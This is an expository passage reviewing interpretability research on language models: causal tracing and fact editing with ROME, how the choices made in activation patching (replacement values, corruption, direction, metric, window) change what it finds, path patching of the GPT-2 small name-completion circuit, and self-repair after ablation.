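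Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they had compiled. Across 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one for 100.0% of the original prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, it gave the correct object the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. The edits therefore worked beyond the original wording and had a limited effect on facts about similar subjects.

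Meng and colleagues then compared edits at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and generalised best to paraphrases at layer 18, close to the tracing peaks at layers 15 and 17. The researchers took this agreement to confirm that the MLPs there store the facts.

However, this agreement is between averages, and tracing effects and editing success can both peak in the middle layers on average even if the trace for a given fact doesn't help predict the best layer to edit. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold the fact, but doesn't show that the model originally stored it there.

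### Does the trace predict where an edit will work?

Hase and colleagues tested the link fact by fact. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and used ROME to edit each one at nine of the model's 28 layers, one layer at a time. They also traced each fact, restoring five adjacent MLP outputs at a time, and took the largest effect over all tokens as the layer's tracing score. They measured the success of an edit by how much of the possible gain in probability it achieved for the new, false object:

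rewrite score = (P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before))

If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, layers with high tracing scores should also have high rewrite scores. The correlation between the two scores was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. Standard methods edit successfully at layers 4 to 9, but tracing scores for many facts peaked elsewhere, such as at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

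Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores is explained by the choice of layer and by the tracing score. The tracing score alone explained 1.6%. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%.

That last figure exaggerates the contrast, because there was little variation left to explain. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure of edits at layer 28. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and four other editing tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more for the trace to explain, yet the trace never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The clearest link came from a task they designed to resemble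 causal tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, but even there the trace added only about 3 points. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, with other window sizes, and when they judged edits by paraphrases.

This refutes the case for using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit for a particular fact. And because edits succeed nearly everywhere, a successful edit doesn't prove that tracing has found where a fact is stored. The traces themselves could still be right. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing revealed the role of MLPs at the last subject token, and note that ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. Their own test compared layers, not tokens. They conclude that where a model carries information and where an edit can best change its answer are separate questions.

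Causal tracing may also be too imprecise to pick out one layer. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced facts in GPT-2 XL under different wordings. The peak was at layer 18 for "The Space Needle is located in downtown" but at layer 14 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three sentences about the Eiffel Tower gave peaks at layers 12, 16 and 20. The weights are the same in every case, so either the model uses different layers for different wordings or the peak is a poor guide to the exact layer. These are only a few examples, and the peaks stayed in the same broad region. A shift of four layers is also smaller than the ten-layer window Meng and colleagues used for MLPs.

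### Why edits work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed one way this can happen. An MLP has more neurons than its output has dimensions, so its second matrix discards many patterns of neuron activity. Some discarded patterns still differ between subjects. A rank-one edit can connect such a pattern to an output direction the MLP doesn't normally use for this fact, creating a new route to the answer.

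In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 by changing activations along a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction that the MLP's output matrix normally discards, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed in an MLP that didn't help recall the original fact. The experiment doesn't show that this was true of the edited layers, so it explains how Hase's result is possible but doesn't settle where the facts are stored.

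Knowing the mechanism may still help with editing if researchers choose the layers differently. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguish MLPs that look up a fact from components that later extract it and turn it into an answer. They argue that methods that only measure the effect on the output, including causal tracing, tend to favour the extraction components. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they located the lookup by finding the layers where a probe's accuracy for the sport rose sharply. For CounterFact, they found the components that write the answer directly to the logits, then the MLPs that feed those components.

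Guo and colleagues fine-tuned only selected components in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and kept the number of trainable parameters the same for each method of selecting components. They tested the edits by asking for the fact in a multiple-choice question, and by retraining the model on half of the edited facts to see whether the other half came back. Edits to the lookup MLPs held up better in these tests. Edits guided by causal tracing often did no better than updating the whole model. These results support Hase's finding about tracing, but count against the broader idea that understanding a mechanism doesn't help to change it. The advantage of editing the lookup MLPs depends on careful analysis of each dataset, which is much harder to automate than a trace.

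### Several paths to the same fact

The researchers discussed so far assume that each fact has a location. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked instead for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject before the model can give the right answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), using 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each model.

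Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German". They first find where processing of the subject can stop. They copy the subject's state after some layer into all later layers, so that those layers can't change it. The path ends at the earliest layer whose copied state still leads the model to answer "German", which is layer 9 in this case.

Next they find which earlier layers the model does not need. They run the same prompt with "Bill Gates", for which the answer is "English", and store the activations. Then they feed Merkel's clean embedding into a later layer and give the skipped layers the activations for Gates. If the model answers "English", the jump was too long. In the example, a jump to layer 5 fails and a jump to layer 4 works. They then repeat the search from the output of layer 4, and the longest jump that works leads to layer 8.

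On average, processing could stop at layer 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen. The Llama figure is close to the tracing peak at layer 4 that *Moir* reports for the same model, although the methods differ. The paths averaged 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step. Nearly all facts needed more than one layer, which is strong evidence against the idea that one MLP stores each fact.

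The evidence that the paths are non-contiguous is stronger for Qwen, where 78.6% of them skipped at least one layer. In Llama only 33.1% did, and the average skip was 0.7 layers, so most of its paths were unbroken runs of early layers.

Hochman and colleagues then let the search continue past the original stopping point. It found a different path for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. On average, these paths were longer (9.47 and 10.47 steps) and ended much deeper (at layers 13.93 and 18.06). For about a third of the facts in each model, joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other also produced a working path. This redundancy resembles the backup components that other researchers have found in attention heads.

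The earlier states on a path also matter. When Hochman and colleagues kept only the state at the end of the original path and replaced everything before it with the other subject's activations, Llama failed on 44.5% of facts and Qwen on 56.1%. Later tokens evidently read information from the subject at several layers along the path. A method that restores one state at a time can miss this, because no single state carries all the information needed for the answer.

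Hochman and colleagues offer an explanation for Hase's result. If recalling a fact takes several necessary steps, an edit may succeed by changing any one of them, whether or not the fact is stored there. The idea fits the evidence, but they did not edit any weights to test it. Testing it directly would mean editing layers on and off each fact's path and comparing the success rates.

The alternative paths show what the layers can do when an experimenter forces information through them, but Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses these deeper layers for recall in an ordinary run. The depth of the paths also depends on what fills the skipped layers. When the researchers used an earlier state of the same subject instead of another subject's activations, the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93. The original paths barely changed, so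 the evidence that recall takes several layers is more reliable than any estimate of where the alternative paths lie.

### Patching weights instead of activations

A component can have a large patching effect because it collects and passes on what earlier components computed, even if its own weights contribute little. To separate these two contributions, *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies parameters instead of activations between a base model and a version of it trained further to follow instructions. The method gives both models the same prompt, then replaces the weights of one attention head or neuron in the base model with those from the trained version. If this moves the base model's internal state towards that of the trained version, the component's weights supply part of the new ability.

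Sun and colleagues compared weight patching with activation patching between the same two models, mainly in Llama-3.2-3B, on tasks such as answering entirely in capital letters. Activation patching identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified neurons in earlier layers. Removing the top heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. On average, 35% of the neurons found to feed the top 20 heads were also among those identified by weight patching. This suggests that the early neurons supply a signal that the heads then gather and pass on.

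A similar division of labour could explain why causal tracing is a poor guide to editing facts, but Sun and colleagues studied instruction following, not factual recall. Testing the idea on facts would require two closely matched models, only one of which can recall the fact, such as versions saved before and after training on it. Even then, weight patching would locate only the parameters that differ between the two. Swapping identical parameters would have no effect, even if both models need them to recall the fact.

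## How do the experimenter's choices change what patching finds?

Causal tracing involves four choices that other researchers make differently, and each can change which components appear to matter. Meng and colleagues corrupted the prompt with noise, copied clean activations into the corrupted run, measured the effect as a change in probability, and patched MLPs ten layers at a time. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists how seven studies, including theirs, handled such choices, and no two followed the same procedure.

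### What replaces the activation

An ablation replaces an activation to remove its information. The replacement can be zero, an average over many prompts (mean ablation), the value from a randomly chosen prompt (resample ablation), or the value from a matched corrupted prompt (counterfactual ablation). Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning inside a network. If a neuron's activation stays between 4 and 6 on every prompt, setting it to zero removes the differences between prompts and also a constant that later layers may depend on.

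*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* demonstrates this in a tiny transformer with weights compiled from a known program rather than learned in training. At each token, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An attention head uses one connection only to get the token's position. Because positions are the same in every prompt, replacing the connection's value with one from another prompt leaves the position intact, and the connection appears irrelevant. Zeroing the connection removes the position, and the connection appears essential. Both results are correct, but only zeroing counts working out the position as part of the task.

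Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It deletes information about the prompt, but it can also "spoof" later layers by inserting false information, or information that conflicts with what the rest of the network has computed. To estimate the damage from deletion alone, they used gradient descent to find the constant that harms the model least. Any damage beyond that must come from spoofing. They tested every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task:

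| Replacement | Fitted constant's damage as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Fitted constant | 100% | 0.907 |

The fitted constant does the least damage by definition, so the percentages had to be below 100. They were still surprisingly low, since nearly nine tenths of the typical damage from zeroing a component came from spoofing. Zeroing also ranked the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation.

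Broad comparisons between groups of components are less sensitive to the choice of replacement. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, zeroed circuits in five models, repeated the experiments with mean ablation, and reached the same conclusions. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, performance on one domain of tasks fell more when the neurons found for that domain were ablated than when other domains' neurons were. This held for zero, mean and counterfactual ablation, although counterfactual ablation lowered accuracy most because it pushes the model towards a wrong answer. The choice of replacement affects circuit size more. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero ablation required larger circuits to maintain good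 performance.

Even real activations can produce an unnatural state when an experimenter combines parts of two of them. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural activations lie on or inside a circle of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate of (r, 0) and the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, r√2 from the origin. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can mislead the experimenter if the new state activates a pathway the model doesn't use on ordinary prompts.

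### Noise or another name

Zhang and Nanda tested whether Meng's results depend on corrupting the prompt with noise. They collected 145 pairs of factual prompts that had the same number of tokens but different answers, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Kinkakuji Temple in Kyoto. GPT-2 XL gave the right answers an average probability of 49.0%. They corrupted each prompt either by adding Gaussian noise to the subject or by replacing the subject with the one from the paired prompt, which they call symmetric token replacement. They then restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at the subject's last token.

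With noise, the effect of restoring MLP activations peaked clearly around layer 16. With swapped subjects, that peak was barely visible. The noise peak was two to five times as high across window sizes, for both probability and logit difference. The evidence that factual recall is concentrated in the middle MLPs is therefore weaker than the original traces suggested. But on addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did, and on multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same result. The methods also test different things, because a swapped subject makes the model recall a competing fact, which the restored activations then have to displace.

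Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings as well as removing information. They looked for evidence in the name-completion task, where they add noise to the second "John". GPT-2 small has three "name mover" heads, which copy a name to the output. On clean prompts, their average attention weight on the correct name is 0.58. With noise, their attention is split between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. This alone is weak evidence, because attention might also be split in a working mechanism that lacked information about which name was repeated.

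A second test, on the S-inhibition heads, is more convincing. These heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads' clean outputs, they recovered the whole logit difference after a name swap (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Restoring them probably had less effect after noise because the noise had also disturbed the heads that read these outputs.

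The choice of corruption matters more with some measures than with others. With the logit difference, noise and swapping detected the same seven heads, and noise also detected 3.0 (layer 3, head 0). With probability, noise missed two of the heads that swapping found. It also made head 0.10 look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps by detecting the repeated name.

Noise and swapping disagreed more on a task where GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. With the logit difference as the metric, both methods found heads 7.10, 9.1 and 10.4. Noise missed two other heads that swapping found, and identified five that swapping did not, three of them apparently harmful.

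Which word is corrupted also matters. With the second "John" corrupted, patching found only one of the three name movers. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the two names in the first clause, patching found all three but missed the S-inhibition heads. They recommend swapping words wherever a matched prompt exists, using noise only where none does, and corrupting different words in turn.

### Restoring or damaging

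Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test what restores the behaviour, while noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test what breaks it. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why the two methods can give different results.

Suppose two components, A and B, feed the output, and each has the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In an OR gate, the output is 1 if either component is 1. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run restores the output, but corrupting A alone in the clean run does nothing because B is still 1. In an AND gate, the output is 1 only if both components are 1. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still 0, but corrupting A alone changes the output to 0. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third case, in which the contributions add up.

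| Output | Gain from denoising A | Loss from noising A | Loss minus gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A AND B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Denoising therefore tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the output when everything else is corrupted, and noising tests whether it is necessary when everything else is clean. A is sufficient but not necessary in the OR gate, and necessary but not sufficient in the AND gate.

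*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a similar result for an idealised model. If several components carry the same information, patching one of them can flip an answer even though deleting the weights behind any single one does not.

A successful denoising patch shows that a component is sufficient only in a narrow sense. It identifies a point through which the necessary information passes, but not everything needed to produce that information. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising finds the embeddings, the head and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains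 the result of the earlier steps.

The last column of the table measures interaction. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the same relation holds for any component A if B stands for everything that bypasses it:

noising effect − denoising effect = Y(both clean) − Y(only A clean) − Y(only B clean) + Y(both corrupted)

They also prove an upper limit on this interaction. This limit is small when the two prompts produce similar activations, or when later layers respond to the changes almost linearly. This explains why Vig and colleagues got about the same result in both directions, since their prompts differed in only one pronoun.

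The two directions can rank components very differently when the prompts are less similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of GPT-2 small by their effect in each direction. The rank correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where one word changes between singular and plural. For name completion, it was 0.919 when the names were swapped and 0.509 when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names. With the three unrelated names, the correlation was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. On the year-completion task, it was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

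In GPT-2 small, noising and denoising missed different heads. Name mover 9.9 had the largest denoising effect, 2.575 logits, but a noising effect of only 0.294. This resembles an OR gate, in which other components make up for the loss. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one did by denoising, because their signal has little effect unless other heads are also working normally.

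Very similar prompts make the two directions agree but can hide part of the mechanism. With swapped names, both prompts contain a repeated name, so four of those nine heads would drop out of the noising top 26. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using small changes to explore what each component tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend using prompts that vary everything the circuit should handle, and noising all components outside it to check that the behaviour survives.

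### Which measure to read

If only two answers are possible, a logit difference of d gives the right one a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−d):

| Logit difference | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Each step adds 2 logits, but the probability rises by 0.38, 0.38 and then 0.10, so the same contribution looks nearly four times as large starting from 0 as from 2. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with a whole vocabulary of possible answers, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. They prefer the logit difference because components add their outputs to the residual stream, so the components' direct contributions to the logit difference also roughly add up.

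Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer, such as the two "negative name mover" heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10. Zhang and Nanda found that after a name swap, the corrupted run gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Their detection threshold was a fall of 0.027. Patching head 11.10 lowered the probability by only 0.022, so they detected the head with the logit difference but not with probability. When they used three unrelated names instead, the starting probability was 0.0005, too low for them to detect either head with probability, though they still could with the logit difference.

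The choice of measure also affects Meng's conclusion that the last token of the subject is especially important. Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs at every token and divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens. With swapped subjects, the ratio was 4.33 in probability but only 1.22 in logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 and 0.77, so by logit difference the middle tokens had the larger total. Part of the last token's prominence therefore came from measuring probability. The totals don't show at which tokens the middle layers have the largest effects, because they include the first few layers, where GPT-2's MLPs have large effects on almost any task.

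Other measures have different weaknesses. The log probability of the right answer stops rising once that answer is the model's top choice. Accuracy changes only when a patch pushes an answer past a threshold, so researchers who rely on it can credit one component with a result that many produced together. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures, which takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most where they disagree.

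Negative components can also make an incomplete circuit look complete. Suppose helpful heads add 6 to the logit difference and harmful heads subtract 3, leaving 3. A proposed circuit with half of the helpful heads' contribution and none of the harmful heads also gives 3. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. One proposed remedy is to use KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution has moved from the original. It counts deviations in either direction as errors, but it also includes changes unrelated to the task.

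### One layer or a window

Zhang and Nanda compared restoring a window of layers together, as Meng had done, with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. Like Meng, they corrupted the input with noise and measured the effects in probability. For windows of three, five and ten layers, joint patching gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. Single-layer patching showed only a weak peak at layer 15.

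The uneven probability scale could explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it, because joint patching typically gave peaks at least 20% higher across the combinations of measure, corruption and window size. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the gap also arises because restoring a whole window prevents corrupted information from re-entering between its layers, and because several layers may perform a computation that none can complete alone. The second case works like an AND gate with inputs A and B, where restoring each input separately gives 0 but restoring both together gives 1.

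The peak effect from patching a window of layers reflects all of those layers together, so Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

### What an optimiser inherits

An experimenter who trains an intervention still has to choose the direction, the replacement value and the objective, or fit some of them too.

Chen and colleagues examined how the patching direction affects learned masks. If training uses noising and rewards small circuits, one connection in each OR gate is enough to preserve the output, so the mask can drop the other. The mask's starting values determine which one remains. The researchers trained masks with 30 random seeds on the name-completion task. Among circuits of 1,000 connections, those trained with noising alone differed from one another in about 90 more connections, on average, than those trained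 with both directions. Both kinds reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, so the training score did not show that connections were missing.

The training objective also affects which heads a learned mask keeps. Training the mask to maximise the logit difference favours removing heads that oppose the right answer, even though they are part of how the model works. Training it to match the model's full output distribution penalises removing those heads whenever doing so changes the model's predictions.

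Li and Janson fitted the replacement value, which avoids choosing it arbitrarily but makes the result depend on the prompts and loss used for fitting. Learning which directions to patch can also push activations outside their natural range. Grant and colleagues found this in a version of distributed alignment search, even where the patched model behaved as predicted. They added a penalty that kept patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. However, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), this penalty reduces deviations from natural activations overall without targeting the harmful ones.

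## How is a circuit traced, and what do single patches miss?

Patching a head shows how much the output depends on it, but not which later components carry its effect to the output. A circuit is a set of a model's components and connections proposed to perform a task, so describing one requires knowing which components feed into which others. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace these connections when they studied how GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to".

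### Patching a single connection

An attention head compares a query vector, computed at the current token, with a key vector at that token and each earlier one. It then copies information from the value vectors at the tokens whose keys match the query best. One head can therefore influence another by changing the other's query or keys, which determine the tokens it copies from, or its values, which determine what it copies.

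Suppose a researcher wants to know whether head 7.9 affects the query of head 9.9. Path patching takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names, and store the activations from both.
2. Run the clean prompt again with 7.9's output replaced by its corrupted value. Freeze all other heads at their clean outputs, but let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute. Record the query that 9.9 would now compute.
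3. Run the clean prompt once more, overwrite only 9.9's query with the recorded one, and let everything after it recompute.

The change in the logit difference in the last run is the effect of the connection from head 7.9 to head 9.9's query. Freezing the heads in layer 8 stops 7.9 from affecting 9.9 through them. In the last run 7.9 has its clean output again, so only 9.9's query and what follows from it differ from an ordinary run. The MLPs are recomputed in the second step, so a route from 7.9 through an MLP to 9.9 counts as direct, which here means only that no other head lies in between.

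Heimersheim and Nanda describe two circuits that give the same results when heads A and B are patched one at a time. In one, B passes A's signal on to the output. In the other, A writes to the output directly, while B reads A's signal and boosts or cancels it. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second circuit.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

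output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path from input to output. To test a hypothesis, the experimenter feeds the clean input to the paths hypothesized to matter and a different input to the rest, then checks whether the output stays the same.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this to test a standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, they help predict "athan". In the standard account, an earlier head marks each token with the identity of the one before it, and the induction head attends to a token marked "preceded by N". The test used a two-layer model without MLPs. This mechanism exists there, but its paths explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's prediction error. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own token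 raised this to 48.6%, and matching on several recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. One of the two induction heads also favoured words that tend to recur, such as names, and including the paths for this behaviour brought the total to 73.5%.

### Working back from the answer

To complete the sentence about John and Mary, a model can find all the names, discard the repeated one and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that carry out these steps. They started from the logits and traced the inputs to each group of heads in turn.

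| Group | Heads | Token where they act | Receiver used to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last | Logits |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Last | Logits |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last | Queries of the name movers |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | Second "John" | Values and keys of the S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | Second "John" | Values and keys of the S-inhibition heads |
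| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | The "and" after the first "John" | Keys of the induction heads |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Last | Logits, with the name movers removed |

Path patching located the heads, and separate experiments tested what they do. To check that the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, passed it through the head's weights as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

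The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and lower the name movers' attention to the first "John". They could do this by signalling which name or which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching in S-inhibition outputs from sentences in which one or both were changed, and found that position matters more than the name. The normal logit difference was 3.55. It fell to 1.77 with the name signal reversed and to −0.99 with the position signal reversed, so that the model preferred "John". With both reversed, it was −3.16.

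The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching these heads with outputs from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position caused at least 88% of the drop that patching the S-inhibition heads caused. Changing the names but not the positions caused less than 8% of that drop. The induction heads here attend from the second "John" to the "and" that followed the first, but the circuit uses them to point to a position, not to predict "and".

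This account predicts that a second mention of Mary should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the clauses, and GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases instead of 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead gave an error rate of 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also left all the MLPs intact. Removing any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of those together reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism.

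### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing heads' activations with their averages over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar and removes the information about which name is repeated.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour. With every head outside the circuit replaced, the logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it. A simpler circuit with half as many heads (13) came closer, within 0.1 of the full model, even though it left out the backup heads, the negative heads and three weaker heads. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Faithfulness also compares averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out. Their own percentages compare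 the outputs example by example and are harder to score well on.

A complete circuit should also fail in the same way as the model. If removing a set of heads K from the circuit leaves a logit difference of 0.5, removing K from the full model should leave about 0.5 too. If the model still scores 3, heads outside the circuit are doing the same job. The 26-head circuit passed this test when K was a random set or a whole group, such as all the name movers, but failed when Wang and colleagues built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The worst gap was 3.09, nearly as large as the model's full logit difference. One K found this way contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, a combination that would be hard to predict from the circuit diagram.

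Minimality requires every head to matter in some context. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads such that, once those were removed, removing the head as well changed the result. The changes ranged from 1.30 for duplicate token head 0.1 to 0.04 for backup heads 9.0 and 11.9. All 26 heads pass only because a change of 0.04, about 1% of the model's logit difference, is enough to pass.

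The name movers' results in this test are odd for heads that supply the answer. Removing 9.9 from the circuit lowered the logit difference by only 0.36, and removing 9.6 when 9.9 and 10.0 were already gone raised it by 0.20. (These sizes are approximate, since the same data put the intact circuit at 2.62, while the faithfulness result implies 3.10.) Yet denoising suggests that 9.9 could be enough on its own. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) repeated the single-head experiment on pairs of prompts with different names. Restoring 9.9's clean output at the last token gave a score of 1.02, so this head alone recovered the full preference for the right name.

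### What happens when the main heads are gone

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching with the name movers removed and found other heads now writing the answer. They used the label "backup name movers" for eight of these heads, which belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%.

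The label covers several kinds of behaviour. Four of the eight heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attend to the right name and copy it, much as the name movers do. Two copy both names equally, one favours the repeated name, and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that head 10.6's contribution to the logit difference grows from 0.07 in the intact model to 0.21 once the name movers are removed.

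Backup heads account for only part of the recovery. The two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, also opposed the answer less as a group, and 10.7 even began to support it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains this change by showing that these heads attend to a name that earlier heads have already predicted, then lower its logit. When the researchers replaced the signal from the name movers, the negative heads no longer had a prediction to suppress and attended about equally to both names, with a difference in attention of 0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10.

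To see how this affects patching scores, suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference, and a later head B supplies whatever A leaves out. On the clean prompt A adds 3, so B adds nothing. On the corrupted prompt neither head has an answer to copy, so both add 0.

| Heads noised | A adds | B adds | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
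| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Noising either head alone scores zero, although removing both destroys the behaviour. This is a known weakness of noising in an OR gate. Denoising finds A easily but misses B, because B's activation on the clean prompt is 0 and copying that into the corrupted run restores nothing. A circuit containing only A would be perfectly faithful, and only the completeness test would show that B is missing, because with A removed the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 3.

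### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. *The Hydra Effect* tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained by Google DeepMind without dropout. Using 1,209 factual prompts, the researchers removed one layer's attention or MLP output at a time by resample ablation. They compared how much that output adds directly to the logit of the model's top answer with how much the logit falls when the output is removed.

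Removing a layer should lower the top answer's logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, and by more if later layers depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less after a layer was removed.

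In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that directly adds 2 logits would then appear to add only 0.6. The response was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the layer's direct contribution explained 92% of the variance in how later layers responded. Almost all of the response at that layer came from MLPs opposing the answer less, rather than from another layer taking over. The experiment shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout may still have strengthened it in GPT-2.

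Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in many late-layer heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, and removing a head sometimes raised the logit.

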